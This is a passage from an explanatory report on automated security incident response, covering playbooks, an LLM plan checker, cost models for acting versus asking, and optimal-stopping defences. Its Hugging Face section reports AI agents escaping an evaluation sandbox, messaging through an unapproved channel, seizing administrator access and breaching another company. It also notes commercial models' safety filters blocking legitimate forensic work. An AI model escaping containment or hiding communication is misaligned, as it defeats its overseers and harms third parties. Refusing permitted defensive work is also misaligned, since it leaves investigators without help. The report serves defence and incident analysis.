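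Four in ten respondents used playbooks from outside their organization, and all of these respondents had changed the playbooks. One interviewee told Schlette and colleagues that published playbooks "never fit the organizational context". Another said that the legal department approves playbooks and actions beforehand, which is pre-authorization in practice. A third thought pre-authorization was important but added that responders sometimes have to act without explicit permission.

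Schlette and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and industry groups, so organisations that take playbooks seriously are probably over-represented. They asked people about their playbooks but did not watch them handle incidents. The study did not measure a gap between what playbooks prescribe and what analysts do, although *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) cites it as having done so. How closely people follow a playbook during an attack remains largely unknown.

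At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, Bridges and colleagues built an imitation company network with simulated users and attacks, and installed six commercial SOAR products as part of a US Navy competition. They watched 24 participants, 21 of them from four Navy SOCs, investigate incidents with and without the products for more than 200 hours in total.

The products made analysts more efficient and reduced switching between screens, but may have made the written case records less accurate or complete. How well a product was configured for the particular SOC mattered a great deal. Participants tended to do slightly worse with the products they preferred, so analysts' preferences are a poor guide to choosing one. Senior participants favoured a balance between automating tasks and helping people decide. The products also differed widely in how much they depended on an internet connection,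 which an attack or the defender's own containment could cut.

These results concern investigation. Bridges and colleagues did not measure whether automatic containment stopped intruders or how often it cut off innocent people. Neither study shows how much damage playbooks prevent.

### Checking a plan before anyone acts on it

In some security operations centres (SOCs), a language model now drafts the response to an incident and an analyst reviews it. A well-written draft may still break the organisation's rules, for instance by calling for a machine to be wiped before anyone has saved the evidence. Barbieri and colleagues tested whether a separate program that uses fixed rules and no AI could catch such mistakes before the analyst saw the draft.

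The study used 200 real, closed incidents from one financial-sector SOC. The models could choose from five actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator passwords, block an outgoing address, and restore a machine to working order. The checker applies three types of rule.

- A mandatory-step rule says that an action must be in the plan when the alert shows a certain pattern. Here, the plan must isolate the machine if there is strong evidence of a reverse shell, which is a connection from a machine out to an attacker that lets the attacker type commands on it. If the action is missing, the checker inserts it.
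- A required-order rule says that one action must come before another. Here, someone must collect evidence before restoring a machine. If the earlier action is missing, the checker puts it in.
- A required-approval rule says that an action may stay in the plan only if the case file shows approval. Here, it covers isolating and restoring machines. If there is no approval, the checker removes the action.

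Suppose a model's plan has one step, "restore host" (a host is a machine). The checker finds no evidence collection before the restoration, so it inserts "collect forensics" and logs an order violation. It then finds that nobody has approved the restoration, so it deletes that step and logs an approval violation. The remaining plan, "collect forensics", obeys every rule, but the machine stays out of service until somebody approves restoring it.

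GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each drafted two plans per incident, one with the rules in the prompt and one without, for a total of 800. Without the rules, 54% of GPT's plans and 36% of Claude's contained a violation. With the rules, GPT's figure fell to 47%, but Claude's rose to 87%. Barbieri and colleagues do not establish why. Telling a model the rules was clearly no substitute for enforcing them, at least with these two models, which their makers have since replaced with newer ones.

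The checker changed 56% of the plans and removed 466 unapproved actions. It did not lower recall, the share of the analysts' own tasks that also appeared in the model's plan. Recall stayed between 74% and 81%, depending on the model and prompt.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the checker left the analysts' tasks alone but had no opportunity to remove them. Of the 466 removals, 431 were restorations, which appear in none of the analysts' records, so removing them could not lower recall. The other 35 were isolations, which matches the number of isolations that only the models proposed. The analysts' own record of no violations also needs caution, because Barbieri and colleagues had no approval logs and inferred approval of the analysts' actions from the tasks the analysts had recorded.

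The approval rules were the only ones that fired. None of the incidents contained the reverse-shell pattern, and none of the models' plans broke the order rule. Barbieri and colleagues ran a separate check with 14 actions and 18 rules to show that the other repairs work, but that check did not measure how often models need them. Nobody has tested how the mandatory and approval rules interact, even though mandatory rules can insert an isolation that nobody has approved and approval rules remove unapproved isolations.

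The checker can enforce only written rules. The models left out 515 administrator password resets that analysts had carried out, about two-thirds of the total, and the checker did not intervene because no rule required a reset. In an incident like the one at the payroll company, that omission could leave the intruder with a working password. The study measured compliance with one institution's rules for five actions and did not test whether the resulting plans would have stopped an attack.

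Removing unapproved actions is also harsh for everyday use. In a second analysis, Barbieri and colleagues had the checker keep the 466 actions and flag them for a person to decide on, as a playbook would at an approval point. The analyst then has more to read but can still approve the actions.

### A language model beside the playbook

In SOCpilot, the model drafts the plan and fixed rules correct it. In Huynh and colleagues' system, fixed rules first set an alert's severity and select the playbook, and a small language model then explains the alert and suggests what to investigate. The model cannot change the severity, the playbook or the firewall. If it fails to respond, the system uses prewritten notes.

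High-risk alerts can lead to immediate containment if the organisation's policy allows it. Medium-risk alerts wait for an administrator, and low-risk ones go on a watchlist. In all 30 test cases, the rules chose the severity and playbook that the designers had specified. This shows that the code follows the designers' table, but the tests did not check whether the table assigns the right severities and playbooks. Huynh and colleagues set the thresholds for the experiment and did not derive them from real traffic.

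They also compared the system's written analysis with and without the model, running each of ten invented alerts three times. The rules and prewritten notes alone passed all the automatic checks in all 30 runs. With the model added, 18 of 30 runs passed, even though filters corrected its output every time, and each analysis took about 38 seconds longer. This delay is harmless on the high-risk route, where containment comes first, but on the medium-risk route it holds up the administrator's decision, which comes after the model's analysis.

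The test conditions favoured the rules. The model was tiny by current standards, with about 1.5 billion parameters, and ran on an ordinary computer. Every alert fell into a category that already had good notes, and the checks measured how well the output followed a set format rather than how useful it was to an analyst. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a model may be more useful for unfamiliar alerts or fragmented evidence. A fixed playbook is also most likely to lack a suitable branch in those cases.

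A playbook that includes a language model can still be a fixed response. In Huynh and colleagues' system, the model only provides commentary. A model could even be used as a detector within a branch. At step 6 of the stolen-account playbook, for example, it might use the logs to classify a second account's activity as normal or abnormal, and code would disable the account if the activity was classified as abnormal. A system in which a model sorts alerts into twenty types, each with its own playbook, is closer to the boundary but still counts as a fixed response.

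If the model instead reads the logs and chooses during the attack whether to disable the account, isolate the server or wait, the response is no longer fixed in advance, even if people wrote every step the model can pick. The playbook file might look almost the same, because a CACAO switch can branch on a judgement such as "looks abnormal" or on an action such as "isolate the server". A checker like SOCpilot's could make the model less dangerous by confining it to permitted actions in a permitted order, but the model would still choose among them.

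## When a response may run without asking a person

In the stolen-account playbook, software can disable the clerk's account without asking but needs a person's approval to disable an administrator's. The payroll company chose this rule by guessing whether a mistaken action or a late one would do more harm. The company can guess more carefully if it writes down exactly what it permits the software to do and puts rough figures on the harm.

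### The terms of a pre-authorization

If the head of security tells the IT team to isolate infected laptops automatically, whoever writes the code has to decide what counts as infected, which laptops to include and when to reconnect them. A full pre-authorization has six parts and settles these questions beforehand.

| Part | The payroll company's version |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Security software on a laptop detects a program copying stored passwords. |
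| Action | Software cuts the laptop off from the company network and the internet. |
| Scope | Staff laptops only, never servers. |
| Duration | Four hours, unless an analyst extends it. |
| Way to undo it | The help desk can reconnect the laptop after a scan and a phone call to its user. |
| Accountable owner | The head of security, who answers for mistakes and reviews the rule every six months. |

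The trigger and the action make up the fixed response, and the other four parts limit the harm it can do. A rule written for laptops but without a stated scope, for example, may also run on the payroll server, which probably has the same security software.

The right duration for a block is harder to choose. The British Library's automatic block had a preset expiry, which the security manager extended. An expiry limits the damage from a mistaken block that nobody notices, but if a correct block goes unnoticed, the intruder can return when it expires.

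The owner must be someone entitled to accept the harm the response might cause. A head of security can probably accept a few laptops being cut off from the network, but a rule that might stop the payroll also needs the agreement of whoever runs payroll. The owner must also withdraw the permission when it no longer makes sense. Nobody was responsible for removing exclusions from Sigma's detection rules when they stopped making sense, and most of the exclusions stayed.

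An organisation can have the technical means to shut down a system without permission to use them, or the reverse. An analyst may be able to isolate any machine in the company but have no authority to do so at three in the morning. A board may authorise the shutdown of a compromised booking system that engineers can't switch off without also switching off payments. Buying response software supplies only the technical means. A drill is a good way to find out which is missing, because someone has to carry out the shutdown and others have a chance to object.

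### Ignoring, acting and asking

When an alert arrives, the company can ignore it, act at once or ask an analyst first. The cheapest choice depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the alert comes from a real attack.
- *L* is the full loss if the attack goes ahead unopposed.
- *C* is the cost of a needless response, such as an employee with no laptop.
- *D* is the loss an attack causes while the software waits for an answer.
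- *h* is the cost of an analyst's review.

On average, the three choices cost:

```
IGNORE         p × L
ACT AT ONCE    (1 − p) × C
ASK FIRST      h + p × D
```

Ignoring the alert does harm only if the attack is real. Acting at once does harm only if the alert is false, assuming that the action stops a real attack before it does damage. Asking an analyst always takes the analyst's time, and if the attack is real, the intruder can do damage before the analyst answers.

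People tend to overestimate *p*. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson explained why, using an imaginary site that has a few tens of workstations and produces a million log records a day. The site suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so about 20 of the million records are malicious.

Give this site a detector that flags 99% of malicious records and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it flags 19.8 of the 20 malicious records. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,980 harmless ones, because there are so many of them. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a flagged record is malicious is:

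```
                 P(attack) × P(alert if attack)
p  =  ---------------------------------------------------------------------
      P(attack) × P(alert if attack) + P(no attack) × P(alert if no attack)

   =  (0.00002 × 0.99) / (0.00002 × 0.99 + 0.99998 × 0.001)

   ≈  0.019
```

Only about 2% of the alerts are real, even though the detector classifies about 99.9% of records correctly. Catching the 1% of malicious records it misses would barely change that share, but reducing false alarms would raise it substantially. Axelsson calculates that if the detector wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of alerts would be real with perfect detection. At the same false-alarm rate, 58% would still be real if the detector missed three in ten malicious records.

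### A laptop and a payment server

The figures below are invented, but their proportions are plausible. They assume that 2% of alerts are real.

| | Staff laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss (*L*) | $50,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Needless response (*C*) | $200 | $500,000 |
| Loss while waiting (*D*) | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Review (*h*) | $30 | $30 |
| Average cost of ignoring | $1,000 | $40,000 |
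| Average cost of acting at once | $196 | $490,000 |
| Average cost of asking first | $430 | $20,030 |

The company should isolate the laptop at once, even though 98 times out of 100 its user will have done nothing wrong. Each of those mistakes does little harm, while waiting for an analyst does much more harm in the other two cases. The company should ask an analyst before taking the payment server offline. Waiting might cost a million dollars if the attack is real, but it probably isn't, and stopping payments unnecessarily costs half a million.

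The company doesn't need to know *p* precisely. Setting the cost of acting equal to the cost of asking and solving for *p* shows that acting is cheaper whenever

```
p  >  (C − h) / (C + D)
```

This threshold is about 0.8% for the laptop and 33% for the server. A rough record of how often each rule has been right may be enough to show whether it falls above or below the threshold.

Permission to act without asking therefore has to be decided separately for each rule. At the US supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, about 0.01% of all network alerts were connected with a successful attack. With *p* that low, the best choice changes even for the laptop. Ignoring an alert costs $5 on average, asking costs $32 and acting costs $200. Isolating a laptop after every alert would waste money, though doing so after a well-chosen trigger could be well worth the cost.

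A more reliable trigger can also make it better to act on the server without asking. If the trigger is a stolen honeytoken and 90% of such alerts are real, acting at once costs $50,000 on average and asking costs about $900,000. A gentler action can also make acting the better choice. Suppose the company could stop the attack just as well by blocking the server's new outbound connections, which would cost $5,000 and let it keep taking payments. Even if only 2% of alerts were real, acting would then cost $4,900 on average, about a quarter of the cost of asking. It is a mistake to decide that a machine is too important for automatic responses before looking at which responses are available.

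### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's biggest omission is that many false alarms can occur at once. It handles each alert separately, as if the hundredth isolated laptop cost the same $200 as the first. Isolating one payroll clerk's laptop is a nuisance, but if the whole department's laptops are isolated on the last day of the month, nobody in the company gets paid.

Axelsson groups his million records into 100,000 events, so a 0.1% false alarm rate means about 100 false alarms a day. His site has only a few tens of workstations. If every false alarm isolated one of them for four hours, hardly any would be left to work on. Having a person review each alarm doesn't scale well either, because a $30 review is possible only when an analyst is free to do it. At ten minutes each, 100 reviews would take nearly 17 hours, and the site's only security officer has other duties.

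The officer would also stop believing the alerts. No one had run experiments on this in computer security when Axelsson wrote, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and other plants. He concluded from these that most operators lose all faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of responding to a real attack. Isolating the payment server stops payments whether or not an intruder is there, so strictly *C* applies in both cases. Including this cost doesn't affect the choice between acting and asking, because an analyst who confirms the attack will isolate the server too. It does make ignoring the alert relatively better, but asking about the server still costs less on average, at $30,030 compared with $40,000 for ignoring the alert.

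Two of the assumptions are optimistic. Containment may fail, for example if the intruder has already taken over a second account. The analyst may reach the wrong conclusion, as the British Library's staff apparently did when they lifted the block. Attackers can also set off false alarms on purpose, which makes past records a poor guide to *p*.

### Acting only when almost certain

One way to keep needless responses rare is to require very strong evidence. Microsoft says its automatic attack disruption feature combines signals from machines, accounts, email and cloud services, and isolates the affected machines or accounts only when its confidence that an attack is under way exceeds 99.99%. According to Microsoft, the feature halts ransomware in three minutes on average, and attackers can now encrypt thousands of devices in under five. Waiting five minutes for approval could therefore give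 attackers enough time to finish the encryption.

If the confidence figure is accurate, acting without asking is much the better choice, even on the payment server. Needless responses would cost $50 on average each time the system acted, while asking would cost about a million dollars. Microsoft says it disrupts 35,000 ransomware incidents a month. If attack disruption handled all of them at exactly that confidence, it would make three or four mistakes a month across all Microsoft's customers.

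These claims come from a sales post that uses threat figures from 2024 and ends by offering a free trial. Microsoft doesn't explain how it checks the 99.99%, how often the feature has cut off harmless users, or how many attacks never reach the threshold. The last number matters because a very high threshold avoids false alarms partly by letting doubtful cases through. Microsoft also writes that its customers became 300% less likely to have devices encrypted, but a likelihood can't fall by more than 100%.

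The post's main example is an attack on a multinational company in early 2024. The attackers targeted about 2,100 user devices, which ran Microsoft's software, and about 1,000 servers, which ran a competitor's. Attack disruption started within two minutes of Microsoft's software recognising the attack, and it saved more than 99% of the devices in the second of two waves. The attackers encrypted all the servers. This is decent evidence that automatic containment can work against ransomware on a large scale, but weak evidence that Microsoft's product is better than its competitor's, because servers and user devices are different targets and Microsoft chose the example.

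It is also unclear whether attack disruption is a fixed response, because Microsoft says the software uses AI to predict the attacker's next move and adapt. It is still a fixed response if people wrote a branch for each predicted move beforehand, but it is closer to an autonomous defender if the software works out its own sequence of actions during the attack.

### Mistakes that happen everywhere at once

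Faulty defensive software can cause harm even when confidence in each alert is high. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update to the data its security software uses to recognise attacks. The software could not handle the new data and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand.

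Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, had an outage of about 25 minutes on 5 December 2025. It was adjusting its web firewall to protect customers from a newly announced flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, when one change exposed an old bug in Cloudflare's code. Websites that account for roughly 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves returned errors.

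Both outages began with a change to a defence, not a false alarm, and engineers sent that change to everyone almost immediately. An automatic response with a badly written trigger could fail in the same way, within seconds, on every machine that has it. A company can learn very little about the cost of 5,000 simultaneous needless isolations from the $200 cost of one.

The usual precaution is to release a change to a few machines first and watch what happens, but the remaining machines go without the new protection until the trial is over. Cloudflare hurried because attackers also knew about the React flaw.

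A company can also cap its automatic responses, for example by letting software isolate up to 20 laptops in ten minutes and requiring a person's approval for any more. The cap would limit the harm from a faulty rule, but it would also limit the response to fast ransomware. In Microsoft's example, a cap of 20 would have stopped the automatic response with some 2,000 devices still exposed. The payroll company might reasonably keep a strict cap on servers but let its most reliable triggers isolate any number of laptops, because it can reconnect them all the next day.

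### Alerts without action at Hugging Face

In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the harm came from defenders acting too late. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. The models got out and spent days inside Hugging Face's systems. Both companies' defences had produced warnings.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder who moved through several of the company's internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's machines at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's later, more detailed report, reports that the agents gained administrator access to several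 clusters at 22:43 that evening. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access.

The agents acted quickly. noze counted 7,677 actions on the Saturday alone, out of about 17,600 in all. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them failed. But more than six hours passed between the first command and the wider administrator access. Although a fixed response takes only seconds, an analyst who knew about the intrusion could also have done a good deal in six hours.

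Hugging Face says its detection system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, found the intrusion through a correlation between several of them. noze says several security tools produced signals, but nothing raised their priority or connected them while the attack was running. These accounts can both be true if the signals were connected only after the attack had ended. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

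In the cost calculation, this change reduces *D*, the loss while waiting. *D* depends on who is awake, so it can vary for the same machine. A company that asks a person first on weekdays might do better to let software act on a Saturday night if nobody will read the question before Monday. Faster paging shortens the wait. Automatic isolation of the affected machines would nearly remove it, but would interrupt harmless work when the alert is false.

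*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was exchanging messages through an unapproved channel, and that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and found the message channel. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

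On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. The people leading the response did not understand how significant the messages between agents were, although another team had seen some of these messages in May. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had reached the internet again by just after midnight on 8 July.

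Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn of its part in the Hugging Face breach until a week after it happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

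Axelsson's argument helps explain the 27 June decision. A test of hacking ability is full of activity that looks like hacking, so one more suspicious event was weak evidence of anything wrong. But pausing a test does much less harm than a break-in at another company, because researchers can run the test again. When *C* is that small, it makes sense to act even if the alert is probably false. Unapproved internet access would have been a better trigger. In an evaluation that permits no internet access, any successful connection is evidence that the confinement has failed, much as a login to a decoy account is evidence of an intruder.

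On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if an alert pages them and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by task or type of agent, and clarifying who may pause work, isolate systems and approve their return.

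People still carry out that pause, so it isn't a fixed response. OpenAI is working on a fixed response that would end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't reply within a short time. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate in hindsight, and a page is useful only if it leads to a different decision from the one in June.

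### The dispute over machine speed

Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that defenders need more AI. Hugging Face says defending an online platform now means using AI "to keep pace". OpenAI wants security and other safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, goes further and calls for taking defensive AI "off the leash" so that it can find and remove threats at machine speed.

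In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Hutchins (2026), the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, points out that attacks have moved at machine speed for decades without AI. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day. In 2003 the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins estimates that one would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes just to read attack data as long as his article.

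He thinks the delay that lets attackers win usually comes after the alert. An analyst confirms it, someone declares an incident, other departments discuss what to do, and then somebody disconnects the machine. The whole process can take days. If disconnecting the machine alone takes 30 minutes, an intruder who takes the average 29 minutes to move to another machine will get there first, even if an AI reads the alert instantly.

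Hutchins recommends fixed responses to alerts that are rarely false, such as those for programs that copy stored passwords. He would have them immediately isolate the machine and lock its user's credentials, which nearly all security software for laptops and servers can already do. He argues that a company can always reconnect a machine and unlock an account, but it can't undo a ransomware attack. In the cost calculation, *C* is small and *L* is enormous. He would rather prevent password theft, for example by keeping passwords in a part of the machine that an intruder can't read.

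*Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a reply to Hutchins, accepts his conclusions but criticises his evidence. Hutchins relies on CrowdStrike's figures for how fast intruders move, but dismisses its figure of an 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled attackers. The criticism is only partly fair. Hutchins mainly objects that the rise doesn't show that AI made intruders faster, and the times CrowdStrike reported were already falling before language models were widely available. His advice also doesn't depend on the cause, because a defender with 29 minutes to contain an intruder has the same deadline whether or not the intruder uses AI.

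Hutchins has weaker evidence about AI attackers themselves. He describes them as rare and expensive, and cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which one model, Claude Mythos Preview, took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. He puts the cost of each success at roughly $8,000 to $42,000. But the model did better the more computation it could use, with no sign of levelling off at the test's limit. The network also had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show how an AI attacker would fare against automatic containment. Two months before Hutchins wrote, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which had defences.

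*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that AI agents now rival and sometimes surpass elite human hackers, and that they work at machine speed and global scale. A worm has the speed and scale but not the skill. SQL Slammer did one thing extremely fast, and a network that blocked it was safe from it. Hugging Face's technical report, as Forlini quotes it, emphasises how many routes an AI agent can try and how quickly it can replace the ones that fail. Hutchins' history of worms is therefore a good reason to let software take the first defensive action without asking a person, but a weaker reason to let it take the second and third without asking.

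The Hugging Face case does not show that an autonomous defender would have done better, either. The company used AI to sort alerts and, after the attack, to reconstruct what the agents had done, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models for the reconstruction, but their safety filters blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. An autonomous defender built on one of the commercial models might have been blocked in the same way during the attack.

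Hutchins also argues that a defending agent has the harder job. It has to work out where the intruder is, what they have taken and whether the containment succeeded while keeping the company running, whereas an attacking agent can usually tell at once whether a step has worked. Hutchins considers the claim that defending agents would beat AI attackers still a hypothesis, because there have been too few real attacks to test it.

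## Working out responses before the attack

When an alert arrives, a company can ignore it, act, ask an analyst or wait for the next alert. One odd login may mean nothing, but the same login followed by two more alerts within minutes is much stronger evidence of an intrusion. Waiting improves the evidence but gives an intruder more time. If the company knows roughly how often intrusions start, how many alerts they cause and how much harm each kind of mistake does, it can calculate the best threshold for acting before any attack begins. During an attack, software only has to compare the evidence so far with that threshold.

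### A model of waiting

In an optimal stopping problem, someone watches a process over time and tries to choose the best moment to end it, as when a homeowner decides which offer to accept. Hammar and Stadler (2022) treat an intrusion this way in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*. In their model, customers and any intruder reach a company's servers through the same gateway, so a defender who blocks it cuts off both.

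The model has five parts:

- The hidden state is either "no intrusion" or "intrusion". The defender cannot observe it directly.
- The observations are counts of severe alerts, milder warnings and login attempts, which arrive every 30 seconds. Harmless activity causes some of each, and an intrusion usually causes more.
- The belief, *b*, is the probability that an intrusion is under way, given everything observed so far. Software updates it by Bayes' theorem after each set of counts.
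- The choice, at every step, is to continue or to act.
- The rewards put a value on each outcome. Running the service earns 10 points a step, and an intruder's presence costs 100 points a step. Blocking the gateway earns 100 points if there is an intrusion and costs 100 points if there is none.

Hammar and Stadler proved that the defender can do no better than follow a rule of this form:

```
ACT        if b ≥ α
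CONTINUE   if b < α
```

Here α is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that depends on the rewards, how often intrusions start and how clearly the alerts reveal them.

The proof compares two graphs of the defender's expected reward against *b*. The reward for acting at once is a straight line, because it is an average of the reward with an intruder and the reward without one, weighted by *b*. The reward for playing as well as possible is a curve that bends upwards, because being sure either way is worth more than being in doubt. The curve never drops below the line, since acting at once is always an option. Acting is best where the two touch, and a curve of this shape can touch the line only along one unbroken stretch. That stretch runs from α to *b* = 1, because acting is best when an intrusion is certain.

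This makes the rule simple enough to inspect. Without the theorem, the best policy might have been to act at 40%, wait at 60% and act again at 80%. The theorem reduces the problem of how best to respond to each possible history of alerts to a search for one number. A head of security can read that number, ask why it is 50% and not 80%, and put it in a pre-authorization. She also has to trust the software's calculation of *b*, which is harder to judge.

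### Three alerts

Suppose the company initially puts the chance of an intrusion at 1%, and an alert is five times as likely during an intrusion as at other times. By Bayes' theorem, each alert then multiplies the odds of an intrusion by five.

| | Odds of an intrusion | Belief (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any alert | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| After one alert | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| After two alerts | 25 to 99 | 20% |
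| After three alerts | 125 to 99 | 56% |

If the threshold is 50%, the software waits through two alerts and acts on the third.

The full model also allows an intrusion to start between alerts. If the chance of that were 1% at each step, the belief would rise to 5%, 23% and 61%, and the third alert would still trigger the action. Steps without alerts also change the belief. If alerts occur in 10% of ordinary steps and 50% of steps during an intrusion, a step without one nearly halves the odds of an intrusion. Leaving aside intrusions that start between alerts, a single quiet step after the second alert would cut the belief from 20% to 12%. The next alert would raise it only to 41%, and the software would wait for a fourth.

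The timing of the response depends heavily on the starting belief. If the company thinks an intrusion is a one-in-10,000 event instead of a one-in-100 event, its belief takes six steps of the same alerts to pass 50%, not three. Axelsson's point about base rates applies here too, but a low base rate delays the response instead of making it unreasonable.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that each alert is new evidence. In the model, the alert counts at each step depend only on whether an intrusion is under way. Real alerts often come in bursts with a single harmless cause. Some ordinary programs, for example, set off one of Suricata's rules with every request they send. Three alerts from such a program are little more evidence of an intrusion than one, but software that multiplied the odds by five each time would put the probability of an intrusion at 56% and block the gateway.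 The company could count repeated alerts from the same rule and machine only once, but somebody would have to think of this beforehand.

### Several actions in order

Blocking the gateway is drastic, and a company would usually try something milder first. Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, therefore give the defender three actions, which it must take in a set order. It first revokes users' login certificates, which shuts an intruder out of stolen accounts, then blocks the internet addresses that the detection software has flagged, and finally blocks the gateway.

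The best policy now has one threshold for each action, and the thresholds never fall as the defender works down the list. The result also assumes that a higher count of alerts is always stronger evidence of an intrusion.

Suppose the thresholds are 15%, 50% and 90%, and the alerts arrive as before. The second alert raises the belief to 20%, so the software revokes the certificates. The third raises it to 56%, so the software blocks the flagged addresses. A fourth alert would raise the belief to 86%, still too low to close the gateway, but a fifth would raise it to 97%, and the software would close it. The payroll company's playbook followed the same principle, but the model derives it from the costs and can attach numbers to it.

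The numbers are reliable only if the assumed losses are realistic. In this version, a needless revocation loses the defender one 30-second step's reward for running the service. A real company would take far longer to issue new certificates, so a more realistic penalty would probably raise the first threshold.

### Results in simulation and on a testbed

Calculating the thresholds exactly takes too long for a sizeable network, so Hammar and Stadler estimated them by trial and error. For this they needed to know how many alerts an intrusion causes. They built a working copy of a company network, with 31 servers and other components, simulated customers and the intrusion detection program Snort. They then ran scripted attacks on it and recorded the alerts. For the three-action version they collected 21,000 steps, or about a week of activity.

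They then used the recorded counts to simulate thousands of intrusions quickly. Their algorithm starts with random thresholds and creates two versions by shifting them slightly in opposite directions. It runs one simulated intrusion with each version, moves the thresholds towards the version that scored better, and repeats. The thresholds settle after 10,000 rounds, or about four hours of computing, all before any attack.

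In the single-action version, Hammar and Stadler trained a neural network that learned to use a threshold, though none was built in. It usually blocked the gateway once the total number of alerts passed about 130. Each alert on this noisy network is much weaker evidence than in the three-alert example. In 80% of simulated episodes, a simpler rule that blocked the gateway at the first alert did so before any intrusion had started. A rule that always blocked it at the sixth step, just after the average intrusion began, acted too early in half of the episodes.

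For the three-action version, Hammar and Stadler tested the learned thresholds in 500 simulated episodes at a time, and in five on the working copy. The policies prevented nearly every intrusion and very rarely used up their actions before an intrusion began. They scored close to an imaginary defender who knows exactly when the intrusion starts, and well above both the first-alert rule and Snort set to block traffic automatically. Scores were slightly lower on the working copy than in simulation. The comparison with Snort is rough because Snort drops individual packets, and Hammar and Stadler chose to count 100 dropped packets as one defensive action.

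The attackers in these tests were easier opponents than real ones. A novice, an experienced attacker and an expert each followed a fixed script of scans, password guessing and known exploits. Hammar and Stadler trained a separate policy for each attacker and tested it against that same attacker. Revoking certificates always stopped the novice, while stopping the expert always took all three actions. A real defender doesn't know which attacker it faces or how many actions will be enough.

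Attacks were also far more common in the testbed than in real life. On average, an intrusion began two and a half minutes into an episode of the single-action version and 50 minutes into an episode of the three-action version. The two companies whose alerts Teuwen and Zambon studied together had one confirmed incident about every nine days. Thresholds calculated for the testbed would be no use to these companies, though they could repeat the calculation with their own intrusion rates.

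Hammar and Stadler say the static attacker limits how far their results apply in practice. They also note that their method learns when to act, but people still choose the actions and their order.

### An attacker who responds

Hammar and Stadler relaxed the first of these limits in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), which turns the problem into a game where the attacker decides when to begin the intrusion and when to break it off. The attacker knows everything the defender knows, including the defender's current belief, while the defender still has only the alerts. Any gain for one is a loss for the other. The defender now has seven actions, from revoking certificates to blocking the gateway.

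The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own. Hammar and Stadler approximated one by having a simulated attacker and defender practise against each other for 500 rounds. In every round, each side worked out its best reply to the other's current strategy, then played a mixture of all its replies so far.

In this version, a best reply to any given attacker is still to act when the defender's belief passes a threshold. But the strategy that came out of the practice rounds acts at random, with a probability that rises with the belief. Randomness helps because this attacker can see the belief. If the defender always acted at exactly 50%, an intruder could work until the belief reached 49% and then leave, whereas a defender that might act at any step leaves the intruder no safe level.

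A random rule can still be fixed in advance. People set the probabilities before an attack, and during it code draws a random number and compares it with them. A head of security would have to approve a probability curve for each action instead of a single number, and a curve is harder to explain to a colleague whose access the rule has just cut off.

As the attacker adapted, Snort and the first-alert rule scored worse, while the strategy that had practised against the attacker scored better. Intrusions lasted an average of two steps (one minute) against the learned strategy and three steps against Snort, though Snort blocked slightly fewer legitimate customers. The first-alert rule cut intrusions to almost nothing, mainly by using all its actions before any intrusion had started.

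Hammar and Stadler take these scores as a sign of the limits of static defences such as Snort, but the learned strategy is also static once in use. It did better because its designers had already let an attacker look for weaknesses in it offline. If the equilibrium is accurate, they could publish the strategy, since an attacker who read it would find no better time to strike.

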